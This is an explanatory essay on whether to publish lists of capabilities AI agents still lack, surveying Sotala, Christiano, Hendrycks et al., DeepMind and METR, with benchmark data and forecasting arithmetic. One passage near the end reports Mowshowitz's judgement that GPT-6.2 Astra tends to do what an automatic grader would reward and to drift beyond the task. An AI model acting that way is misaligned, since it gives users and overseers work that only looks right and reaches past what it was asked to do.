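# Should researchers publicly list the capabilities that general AI agents still lack?

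## What a list of missing capabilities is, and why publishing one is disputed

A list of missing capabilities is a public statement of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems still cannot do and would have to do to count as general agents. Academics publish such lists in survey papers, testing organisations publish them in evaluation reports, and critics of AI companies include them in essays and interviews. People who want to know how close general AI is use the lists as evidence. Engineers who want to build it can use them as a set of things to fix, so some researchers who worry about the dangers of advanced AI hesitate to publish what they think is missing.

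### Agents, gaps and bottlenecks

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching, writing, running code, checking the result and trying again. A general agent can do this over many steps in most kinds of intellectual work. For example, an office manager told to "move us to the new building by June" has to compare leases, brief a lawyer, negotiate with the phone company and deal with unexpected problems, such as lifts that are too small for the server racks. A general agent given the same instruction could do everything except the physical work.

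Much of the literature discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), and authors disagree about how general a system must be to qualify. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a stricter standard, the top level of a five-level scale that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed in 2025. An agent at that level can fulfil "the entire suite of human cognitive tasks across all domains", which no single adult can do. The length of a list of missing capabilities therefore depends largely on the standard its author chooses.

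A capability gap is something a competent person can do that current agents cannot do, or cannot do reliably. A new bookkeeper told on Monday that one client wants invoices in euros will still be sending them in euros on Friday. An agent that must be told again every session has a gap, even if it knows far more tax law. Many gaps are a matter of degree. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* measured how unevenly the company's own agents performed at AI research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and handled 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

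A bottleneck is a gap that holds back the whole system, so closing other gaps helps little until that one is closed. A restaurant whose only oven is full can't serve more roasts by hiring another cook. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, which is limited by its weakest parts however good the rest are. In their example, an AI that scored 90% overall on their scale but zero on storing long-term memories would still have a kind of amnesia and be of limited use. Bottlenecks matter more to this dispute than gaps in general because engineers can use them to decide what to work on, and forecasters can use them to decide what to watch.

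### Five levels of detail

A statement about a gap can give away very little or a great deal. Take an agent that forgets last week's work. Someone who has noticed this could report it at any of five levels of detail:

1. Existence: today's agents lack at least one ability that general work requires.
2. Name: agents cannot carry what they learned last week into this week's work.
3. Test: show the agent a new format for the balance sheet on Monday, ask for a balance sheet the following Monday without repeating the instructions, and count how often it gets the format right.
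4. Cause: the model inside the agent stops learning when its training ends. Whatever it meets afterwards has to fit into a limited stretch of text that it can read at once, and new text pushes out old.
5. Method: attach a small module that goes on adjusting the model's weights, the internal numbers that fix its behaviour, as new experience comes in.

Published work sometimes only names a missing capability. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) lists problems that come before AGI, and its entry on this one states only that a plausible AGI must acquire new knowledge without destroying old knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues supply tests. One of their sample questions is what the main conflict was in a film that the user showed the system last weekend, and they gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero on long-term memory storage. Later in the same paper, they describe in one sentence a method close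 to the module described above. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) describe causes (limited reading windows, and add-on memory systems that leave the memory outside the model) and then recommend their own architecture. Authors move between these levels of detail within a few pages, so deciding whether to publish "a list" often means deciding which paragraphs to cut.

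A test can change what people think the gap is. By late 2026 researchers had built many ways for agents to store notes between sessions, so plain forgetting was no longer the whole problem. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, describes an experiment in which the facts changed after the agent had recorded them. An agent that only ever added notes scored 0.21, lower than the 0.31 scored by an agent with no memory. Publishing only the name of the gap, "agents forget", would have led engineers to build bigger stores of notes, which would have made things worse on this test. From the scores, engineers can see a narrower problem, which is how an agent should drop a note that is no longer true.

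From here on, "list" covers the names of missing capabilities and tests for them. A bare statement that gaps exist doesn't count, because nobody can check it or start work from it. The word also excludes causes and methods, because a diagnosis or a method is itself research into making AI more capable. Someone who publishes a method has already done some of the work that a name might only prompt others to do. Whether to release such research is an older argument, and a person could want it kept private and still favour publishing lists. The distinction isn't always clear, since a good test often gives a clue to the cause, as in Bronsdon's example.

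Some people deliberately choose how much detail to disclose. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, named a missing capability when he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the most fundamental problem with current models was that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". When Patel asked how developers would have to rethink training to fix it, Sutskever said that he had many opinions but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely", and did not elaborate.

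### The dilemma

In 2023, Kaj Sotala, who had earlier co-written a study of how well people predict AI, posted a question online about this dilemma. He sometimes had thoughts about why AGI might be further off than many people around him believed, but he did not know whether or how to share them publicly. He argued that a list of capabilities that an AGI would need, and that nobody seems to be making progress on, also gives other people a roadmap for focused research. He then made the stronger claim that any account of the missing capabilities clear enough to convince people also seems clear enough to get them thinking about how to achieve those capabilities.

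If that stronger claim holds, careful wording cannot solve the problem, because an author cannot persuade without also guiding. The claim depends on whether persuading and guiding require the same details. A vague statement that gaps exist does little of either, since it may slightly shift a reader who trusts the speaker but doesn't show anyone what to build. Naming specific gaps and testing for them does both much better. A score of zero on memory is hard to dismiss, and it also shows developers which capability is lacking. But a reader can accept that a gap exists without knowing how to close it, and a developer who already knew about the gap gains nothing from seeing it in print. The claim is therefore most plausible for gaps that developers have overlooked or underrated, and much weaker for those that every laboratory is already working on.

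Not publishing a list can also do harm. Sotala named four harms that apply if people do think AGI is closer than it is. Many suffer serious distress because they believe it is imminent. Some make bad decisions about their own lives, such as not saving money because they expect it to stop mattering soon. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, may choose the wrong projects and neglect foundational work that takes a long time to produce results. And if the advances they predicted fail to arrive, those researchers get a reputation for raising false alarms.

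He was less confident that a list would help anyone predict AGI, because the core abilities seemed to him to depend more on insight than on steady work, and insight is very hard to forecast. He thought a list was more likely to help people plan. If they knew which abilities would stay missing for a while, they could work out what sort of society the existing abilities would produce and which uses of AI to encourage in the meantime.

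Sotala also reasoned that if AGI is not near, that will become obvious fairly soon, and that his reasons for thinking so were unlikely to be unique, so someone else would probably publish them before long. This seems to make publishing them harmless, but he pointed out that it also means there is little benefit in publishing them first.

Suppose that someone else would publish the same list three months later. Publishing now gives readers three extra months of better information and gives developers a head start of at most three months. If the delay were only a week, both effects would be smaller. The prospect of someone else publishing soon therefore lowers the stakes, but it doesn't settle whether the benefit is greater than the harm. Sotala thought the point weakly favoured writing the arguments up, because sparing people distress even a little earlier is worth something. Someone who fears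 the developers' head start more than the distress would draw the opposite conclusion from the same premises.

### Who publishes, who withholds, and what they gain

Other researchers promise the effect Sotala warns about. Akinrele and colleagues at the University of Alabama say that their taxonomy, architecture and evaluation framework together "offer a roadmap for advancing AI systems", and they present this as a reason to read the paper. A survey that sorts a field's open problems also benefits academics, because it gives students topics and other authors something to cite, and a gap with a recognised name helps justify a grant. Publishing such a survey would be uncontroversial in most sciences, and an academic who expects general AI to do more good than harm faces no dilemma in doing so.

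Evaluators, the organisations that test AI systems for dangerous abilities, have argued the question more explicitly. In 2023 Paul Christiano wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* at the request of ARC Evals, the evaluation group that later became METR. He wanted the group to share its tasks, results and observations about agents' strengths and weaknesses. He conceded that a better understanding of limitations could inspire researchers to make faster progress. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration, partly because people who work with the models every day already have a sense of their limits that people outside the field lack.

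Christiano had encouraged the group's work from the start, and he acknowledged that this could make his view look biased. He replied that he had backed the work because he already thought its benefits far outweighed its harms. ARC Evals was more cautious than he was at that point, and its first published evaluation left out transcripts, the details of the agents and any detailed discussion of their weaknesses. Publishing capability results has since become part of METR's regular work, as in the November 2026 update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Evaluators have a need to publish that academics do not, because their findings can change laws or companies' precautions only if the people responsible for those laws and precautions hear about the findings.

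AI companies have both published and withheld research on capabilities. In its earlier *Research acceleration* post (September 2026), OpenAI argued for openness because society must govern AGI democratically, which requires an informed public debate about what the systems can do. Such reports also show customers and investors how far the products have come, and admitting a few weaknesses makes the claimed strengths easier to believe. Anthropic, however, said in 2023 that it rarely published work on capabilities because it did not want to speed up AI progress.

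The same company later limited what an outside evaluator could print. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that it described the redactions as removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic could have given that reason because it feared a faster race or because it wanted to protect its lead, and outsiders have no good way to tell which. Sutskever's silence is just as hard to interpret. His company had raised $3 billion to do research first and work out later how to make money, so he may have been protecting its ideas, which were its main asset, but his silence would have looked the same if those ideas had been weak.

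Sceptics, who doubt that general agents have arrived or are about to, have the most direct use for a list. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, replied with a verdict of "proto-AGI" and named what he still found no public evidence for: dependable human-level performance in every part of ordinary life, invention without a set goal, and better performance than people in most paid work. Committing to a list in advance protects sceptics against charges of being evasive about what is missing or of changing their criteria after each new release.

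Sceptics who think general agents would be harmless, or that nobody will build them for a century, see no risk in publishing their reasons for doubt. Sotala was in a more awkward position because he thought that AGI might well be distant but also that hastening it could do great harm. Safety researchers would most need to hear the doubts of colleagues who share both views.

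## What published lists name, and how their entries have aged

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025, contains one of the most detailed public lists of missing capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a definition precise enough to score, so they used a well-educated adult as the standard and counted the points a system fails to earn as its gaps. Over the next thirteen months, other researchers made lists using quite different methods, and AI systems improved enough to show which entries had been good choices.

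### Ten abilities of ten points each

The ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed it over more than a century by finding which tests the same people tend to do well on. Hendrycks and colleagues split each ability into narrower ones and wrote sample questions for them. Each of the ten is worth 10 points, and a system that earns all 100 counts as AGI. They left out physical skills because they wanted to measure mental ability, not the quality of a system's motors and sensors.

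Anyone can apply the definition by manually asking a system questions of these kinds and grading the answers. Because the questions aren't fixed, two graders may arrive at different totals, but the scores are harder to inflate. Companies sometimes train on material close to published test questions, and a system that has mastered the questions in a dataset may still lack the skill they were meant to test.

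The table gives the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), with an example of the kind of task behind GPT-5's missing points.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | A kind of task on which GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Current affairs and popular culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback |
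| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Repeating a spoken sentence in a deeper voice |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Noticing that Napoleon never campaigned in South Africa |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Judging which flat pattern folds into a cube |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Telling whether two made-up words rhyme |
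| Speed | 3 | 3 | Drawing circles quickly with a mouse |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

GPT-5 lost 43 points in total, including 10 for memory storage and 7 for speed. It lost the speed points mostly because it was slow with images, sounds and a mouse. By this scoring, such slowness is nearly as serious as being unable to learn anything new.

The total is a sum, so no single ability can move it by more than ten points. A system with full marks everywhere except memory storage scores 9 × 10 + 0 = 90, which is the case of amnesia that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about. Full marks for memory storage alone would have raised GPT-5's total from 57 to 67. Other ways of combining the scores give quite different results. If memory storage were worth 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5 would score 57/90 × 70, or about 44. If the total were the lowest of the ten scores,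 which is closer to the comparison with an engine held back by its weakest part, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, and the total would not show two years of obvious progress.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that equal weights are one choice among many, and they advise reporting all ten scores, not only the total. Anyone using the list to judge how much work remains should follow that advice, because the missing 43 points would not all take the same effort to earn.

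### How hard each gap looked in 2025

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, tried to estimate that effort. Adam Khoja had co-written the definition, and Dan Hendrycks contributed heavily to the article, so it is close to a sequel. They sorted advances in AI into three sizes:

- Business-as-usual research and engineering makes steady gains.
- A standard breakthrough is an advance like OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering.
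- A paradigm shift reshapes the field, as the pretrained Transformer did, the design behind today's language models.

Khoja and Hiscott thought continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, probably needed a standard breakthrough. They expected business-as-usual work to close every other gap and didn't think any gap needed a paradigm shift.

Their evidence was strongest where two generations of models had been tested on the same benchmark. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of where things are as the viewpoint moves, the same two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%, still below human performance. Two more gains of the same size would close either gap.

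For other entries, Khoja and Hiscott compared companies. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions that a model must answer without the internet. Anthropic's Claude models gave false answers far less often, so at least one developer already had a better method. For sound, a start-up called Sesame had built voice models well ahead of those from the largest companies, and Khoja and Hiscott inferred that the large companies were not trying very hard.

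They also argued that one entry, labeled "reasoning", mainly described a problem with seeing. Models did worse than most people on visual pattern puzzles, but top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when someone described the same puzzles in words. The models' scores had also fallen sharply when an engineer enlarged the grids in ARC-AGI, another set of pattern puzzles, without changing their logic. A developer who relied on the "reasoning" label would have worked on the wrong problem.

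The case for world modelling (an intuitive grasp of how physical things behave) was much weaker. IntPhys 2, a test from Meta, measures whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, and the best models did only slightly better than chance. There was no upward trend to extrapolate, and Yann LeCun, among other researchers, had argued that this ability might need more fundamental advances. Khoja and Hiscott replied that general progress tends to raise many scores at once. That is a reasonable hope, but it would apply equally to any gap.

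For continual learning, they relied largely on what company heads had said in interviews. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that many ideas close to existing ones might work, including updating a model's weights mid-conversation. Executives have reasons to sound optimistic, but they also know about work that outsiders haven't seen. Khoja later gave dates for when the whole set of gaps would close.

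The article names and gives tests for most of the gaps, and gives a probable cause for several. A developer can learn much more from it than from the ten scores alone.

### Missing tests, open problems and failed tasks

A published gap can be in how AI is evaluated rather than in what it can do. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) listed ten abilities that Google DeepMind expects to matter for general intelligence: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning and self-restraint, problem solving, and social cognition. They identified five for which the "evaluation gap" was largest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions, and social cognition.

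An evaluation gap is a missing measurement, so listing one doesn't imply that models lack the ability. If nobody has a good test of attention, current models may be excellent at it or hopeless. On the scale from existence to method, DeepMind published names. It named five abilities and offered prizes for tests that would reveal any weaknesses, without announcing that its models were weak at them. The contest offered $200,000, half as two $10,000 awards for each ability and half as four $25,000 grand prizes. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to submit tests, which they could try out on leading models.

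DeepMind's scoring method also changes what counts as a gap. DeepMind proposes giving each task to a demographically representative sample of adults and measuring where each AI system falls in the distribution of their results. A model might then do better than most adults on memory and worse than most on social cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare models with a well-educated adult who is proficient in everything, so a model could match a typical adult on DeepMind's scale and still have a gap on theirs.

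The two sets of ten overlap only partly. DeepMind has no separate entry for speed or mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues have none for metacognition or attention, and they count planning as part of reasoning and give it one point in a hundred. That seems too little for assessing agents, because an agent that plans badly will fail at most long jobs.

For their August 2026 taxonomy, Akinrele and colleagues looked for limitations that kept coming up in other people's papers on agents. They sorted fifteen of them into five groups: keeping an internal state, pursuing goals, monitoring oneself, interacting with an environment, and learning. This method shows finer differences than a score does. Hendrycks and colleagues give memory storage a single score of zero, while Akinrele and colleagues separate three problems. An agent may lose information between sessions. It may keep the information but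 fail to revise a belief when new evidence contradicts it. Or it may get worse at old tasks when it learns a new one (catastrophic forgetting).

The drawback is that the summary of the taxonomy gives each gap an objective and a limitation, such as planning that is "brittle over long horizons", but no score that would count as success. A reader in 2028 will not be able to tell from the list whether a gap has closed. A survey is also only as current as the systems in the papers it covers, and this one came out a month before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra.

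One of the fifteen entries is doubtful in any case. Akinrele and colleagues list agents' lack of their own drives and dependence on outside goals as a limitation. An agent does need to break "move us to the new building" into smaller goals. But an office manager who organises the move because her boss asked her to is no less competent for not having thought of it herself. Likewise, a general agent could do everything a user wants on request, without drives of its own, though some researchers hope to build minds that have them.

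In its November 2026 report on research acceleration, OpenAI started from the jobs its staff gave to agents. Agents finished 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in March and 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

These figures come from real work, so they are more relevant to general agents than a quiz about cubes, but they are harder to interpret. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. Such a change could raise the overall success rate even if the agents did not improve. Suppose that agents do only two kinds of job, and that their success rates stay at the 79% OpenAI found for monitoring training runs and the 25% it found for writing inference code. If monitoring makes up a fifth of what researchers delegate, the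 overall success rate is about 36%. If researchers notice what the agents are good at and increase monitoring to half of the total, the rate rises to 52%.

A failure rate for a type of job also doesn't show which ability was missing. An agent that fails to write good inference code might have misunderstood the system, planned badly, or not noticed its own mistake. Interviews with OpenAI's researchers, reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), give a partial answer. The researchers criticised the agents' judgement about research and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about. But they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep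 their advantage in ideas.

The same staff would give up a lot to keep these flawed agents. In a hypothetical question to 101 people, the median answer was to sacrifice 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access. An uneven agent can evidently be very useful when people are there to do the parts it fails at, but this doesn't show that it could work without them.

Anthropic's figures are only a weak check on OpenAI's. Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" meant doing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI instead measured success without any intervention on tasks that researchers had chosen to delegate.

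### Which gaps had closed by late 2026

In August 2026, a year after GPT-5 came out, the web page for Hendrycks and colleagues' *A Definition of AGI* still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. People who quote GPT-5's 57% are describing a model several generations old, and they have to turn to other tests to find out how current models do on each entry.

On-the-spot reasoning has changed most. GPT-5 had scored zero on adaptation, the task of working out an unstated rule from feedback. ARC-AGI-3, a later relative of the pattern puzzles, tests something close to it by placing a system in unfamiliar environments that it must explore to solve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 99.9%, and on 96% of the levels the model used its actions more efficiently than OpenAI's human baseline. Efficiency matters because a program with unlimited tries could solve many puzzles by trying everything.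 The gap has closed on this kind of task. Khoja and Hiscott had expected routine work to be enough, but OpenAI credits years of research and large bets on several parts of training, so it isn't clear that the work was routine.

Part of the earlier gap came from how people ran the models. OpenAI found that two API settings improved the ARC-AGI-3 score of an older model, GPT-5.6. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning as it worked, and the other compacted old text to make room for new. A list based on such scores can include a gap that disappears when someone changes a setting.

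Guessing, which most researchers call hallucination, is a gap that Google's models have closed but OpenAI's have not. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge across fields such as law, health and software, and the firm calculates a hallucination rate from the answers. The rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, among those it did not get right. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%, the lowest of any model, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for the November release of GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper Sol.

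These rates are shares of the questions a model didn't get right. If two models each get 60 questions out of 100 right, one with a rate of 59% answers about 24 of the other 40 wrongly, and one with a rate of 4% answers about two wrongly. So Astra's 59% doesn't mean that most of its answers are false. Comparing it with GPT-5's score of just over 30% on SimpleQA also doesn't show that OpenAI's models have become worse, because that score was a share of all questions, and the questions were different.

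A model can also keep its rate low by declining to answer whenever it has any doubt. Artificial Analysis therefore publishes a net score that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals, so a model with as many right answers as wrong ones scores zero. Gemini 4 Argon did not reach the top three on that score despite its record low rate. Still, the best models have clearly improved. In November 2025 the leaders scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 33 when it led the table some months later. By autumn 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon had 54, even though Artificial Analysis had by then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

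Khoja and Hiscott were therefore right that developers could make large gains against guessing. But GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second on the same firm's overall index of intelligence, so a developer can build one of the most capable models in the world without making those gains. "AI systems hallucinate" was a fair entry in 2025, but by the end of 2026 an accurate entry would have to name the models it applies to.

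Publishing sample questions doesn't seem to have inflated scores on this test. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the questions it had released with their scores on the questions it had kept private, and the average difference was 0.2 points. If developers had trained their models on the released questions, scores on those questions should have been noticeably higher.

Evidence on vision is more favourable than it was a year ago, but it comes from different tests. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Artificial Analysis's ranking of how well models build interactive three-dimensional scenes, in which human graders choose between the results. A model builds these scenes by writing code from a written brief, so it can do well without being able to judge from a picture which pattern folds into a cube. Artificial Analysis's trial robotics test comes closer, since it measures how well language models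 understand, plan and act in the physical world. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on it, Sol 78 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 75.

Artificial Analysis is already writing harder robotics tasks because models from OpenAI and Anthropic can do most of the basic ones. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that the abilities AI research requires were also rising fast and becoming harder to measure. As tests become too easy, a list may stop showing gaps that still remain. IntPhys 2 tests whether models can tell if the events in a video could really happen, but the scene-building ranking and the robotics trial don't. A good score on either is a reason to expect progress on visual and spatial reasoning, but not enough to remove world modelling from the list.

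### Memory, and gaps that depend on the wording

The hardest entry to update is long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero and which Hendrycks and colleagues considered perhaps the most significant bottleneck. Their sample questions test behaviour, such as whether a system can recall a grocery list that the user mentioned on an earlier day. An agent that writes notes after each conversation and searches them before the next can do this, so on a plain reading of the test it should earn points that GPT-5 did not.

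Hendrycks and colleagues might not award those points, because they call such aids "capability contortions", meaning the use of a strong ability to cover for a weak one. In their main example, developers give a model huge amounts of text at once so that it doesn't have to remember anything. They object that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks. They also argue that search tools hide a model's unreliable recall without giving it a growing store of its own experience.

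The entry combines a claim about what AI systems can do with a claim about how engineers should build them. Someone who hires a bookkeeper doesn't care whether he remembers that a client wants invoices in euros or wrote it on a sticky note. If notes do everything that memory does, the gap should count as closed on a list of missing capabilities, even if the solution is inelegant. By that standard, the zero is out of date for simple recall.

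The difference between notes and learning shows up in behaviour on tasks harder than the grocery list. Notes pile up and begin to contradict one another, as they did in Bronsdon's experiment. A bookkeeper gets faster and makes better guesses after a year with the same client, and a folder of notes may not produce that improvement. Akinrele and colleagues found that agents still did not reliably revise their beliefs. Methods for continual learning worked better under controlled conditions than in open-ended settings, and what a system had learned earlier did not consistently help it learn the next thing.

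General AI agents still do not revise outdated beliefs or get better at a job by doing it. These narrower gaps would have been better entries in 2025 than "cannot store memories", because people could have tested them without arguing about whether notes count as memory.

Speed has a related flaw. GPT-5 often took a long time to answer when it reasoned at length, and Khoja and Hiscott observed that it sometimes did so on tasks that needed little reasoning. A slow answer may therefore reflect a choice about how much computing to use, and the same model can be fast or slow depending on its settings. Some of the seven points that GPT-5 lost were for things that people do faster, such as steering a mouse. But a developer can reduce some delays just by paying for more hardware or accepting a less careful answer, so speed is a different sort of gap from being unable to learn.

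Some gaps reopen after people have stopped worrying about them. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of answering questions about software, because it more often left out key facts. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, a more general weakness that he had thought was in the past. He says it also tends to do what an automatic grader would reward and to drift beyond the task. His evidence is his own impression and mostly negative reactions from users, which is weaker than a controlled test.

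If he is right, the published lists barely cover this gap. DeepMind's list includes social cognition, but as an ability that lacks good tests. Hendrycks and colleagues include questions about other people's beliefs, such as whether a shopper who picks up a can of crisps is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. A model can answer that correctly and still misunderstand the person asking.

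## What a public list adds to forecasts and to preparation

An incomplete list could still be worth publishing if it helps people predict when general agents will arrive and prepare for them. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. A list splits a vague forecast into parts that people can check.
2. Forecasting the parts gives a better forecast of the whole.
3. Governments, companies and safety researchers act differently when they have better forecasts.
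4. What they do differently reduces harm.

Lists of missing capabilities make forecasts easier to check, but there is little evidence that they make forecasts more accurate. There also seems to be no documented case of a government or company changing a policy because someone named an ability that AI lacked, although OpenAI has restricted work on a model after finding that it might have a dangerous ability.

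### Making a forecast checkable

In September 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in many disciplines by the end of 2026 or 2027. A few weeks later Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said AGI was about a decade away. Khoja and Hiscott point out that nobody can compare such forecasts while each speaker may mean something different by AGI. Clark and Karpathy might not disagree. If both predicted when AI would pass particular tests, such as recalling a conversation from last weekend or judging whether a filmed event is physically possible, at least one of their predictions would probably fail within a couple of years, and everyone could see which one.

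Psychologists have found that experts make better judgements when they can break a problem into pieces and quickly learn whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, applied this research to forecasts of human-level AI. Most forecasters had no feedback, since nobody had built the machine, and a surprising number had not broken the problem down either. Gaps of fifty years were common among the paper's 95 dated predictions. The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's, but Grace showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that this result came from a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

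Short-range predictions about specific abilities give forecasters feedback. In December 2024 a forecaster who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence registered predictions for the end of 2025, including five about benchmark scores and one about AI companies' revenue. A year later she could see that her benchmark predictions had been somewhat too high and her revenue prediction much too low. Someone who had predicted only the year of AGI would have learned almost nothing about their accuracy in that time.

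A list gives this benefit only if its entries come with tests and pass marks.

### Five listed gaps and one that nobody listed

Forecasts for individual gaps are easier to check than to combine. Suppose a list names five gaps, a general agent needs all five closed, and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance of closing by the end of 2030. The chance that all five close by then is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, if progress on each is independent of the others, but 80% if they all depend on the same advance and so close together.

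Reality is probably somewhere in between. Suppose AI progress has a 70% chance of staying fast and a 30% chance of slowing down. Each gap has a 95% chance of closing if progress stays fast and a 45% chance if it slows. Each gap still has an 80% chance overall, since 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.8, but the chance that all five close is now 0.7 × 0.95⁵ + 0.3 × 0.45⁵, or about 55%.

The chance of closing all five gaps could even be below 33%, the figure for independent gaps, if developers had to choose between them and work on one delayed another. In the extreme case, exactly one gap stays open in every possible future. Each gap could then still have a 20% chance of staying open, but the chance of closing all five would be zero. A forecast therefore needs the five individual estimates and an estimate of how the gaps depend on one another, which published lists rarely include.

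A missing entry can distort a forecast just as much. Suppose general agents also need a sixth, unlisted ability that has only a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. In the middle row of the table, its chance is 65% if progress stays fast and 15% if it slows.

| How the gaps are related | Chance that the five listed gaps close | Chance that all six close |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 33% | 16% |
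| Partly dependent on the general pace of progress | 55% | 35% |
| All tied to the same advances | 80% | 50% |

A forecaster who doesn't know about the sixth gap is too confident by between 16 and 30 percentage points. A false entry on the list makes the forecaster not confident enough. For example, it is doubtful that agents need drives of their own, for the reasons given in the previous section. If one of the five listed gaps is also something agents don't need, a forecaster who treats the gaps as independent should multiply four probabilities instead of five, which gives 41%.

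People are bad at noticing omissions of this kind. In *Fault Trees*, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people diagrams of the reasons a car might not start. The diagrams had between four and eight branches, such as a weak battery or a defective fuel system, plus one for "all other problems". People were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". Readers of a list of missing capabilities face much the same task, and a tidy list of ten abilities looks complete. An entry for "anything else" helps, but readers may still overlook what is missing, as people did with the car diagrams, which had a similar entry.

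### Khoja's dates, and gaps that need a new idea

Adam Khoja, whose article with Hiscott sorted the gaps by difficulty, is one of the few people to have published a list and then put dates on it. In October 2025 he estimated a 50% chance that by the end of 2028 a company would release a model scoring above 95% on the definition of AGI he had co-written, and an 80% chance that this would happen by the end of 2030. These estimates imply that if no such model appears by the end of 2028, there is a 60% chance of one in the following two years. The chance per year, given that none has appeared yet, therefore rises from about 20% before the end of 2028 to about 37% in 2029 and 2030.

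Khoja's dates depend heavily on the entry for long-term memory storage, which is worth ten points. A model that made no progress on it could not score above 90, and passing his threshold would require more than half of those points. He and Hiscott equate this gap with continual learning, which they thought was the least certain gap and the only one that needed a breakthrough. His 80% forecast therefore implies at least an 80% chance of at least a partial breakthrough in continual learning by 2030. The article does not state that chance separately. If it did, a critic who accepted everything else could dispute that number and work out a new date.

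The other gaps would also each have to be nearly certain to close, or they would have to close together. GPT-5 lost most of its points in seven areas. If all seven gaps had to close, and they closed independently, each would need about a 97% chance of closing for the overall chance to be 80%. The real requirement is a little looser, because a model can miss up to five points and still pass.

Armstrong and Sotala explain why the breakthrough is so hard to date. They distinguish "grind", meaning lots of work and money, from insight, meaning a new and unexpected idea. People predict grind fairly well. Video games, for example, take a great deal of creative work, and their release dates are often too optimistic but seldom absurd. Insight is much harder to predict. Their example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict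 when someone would prove it.

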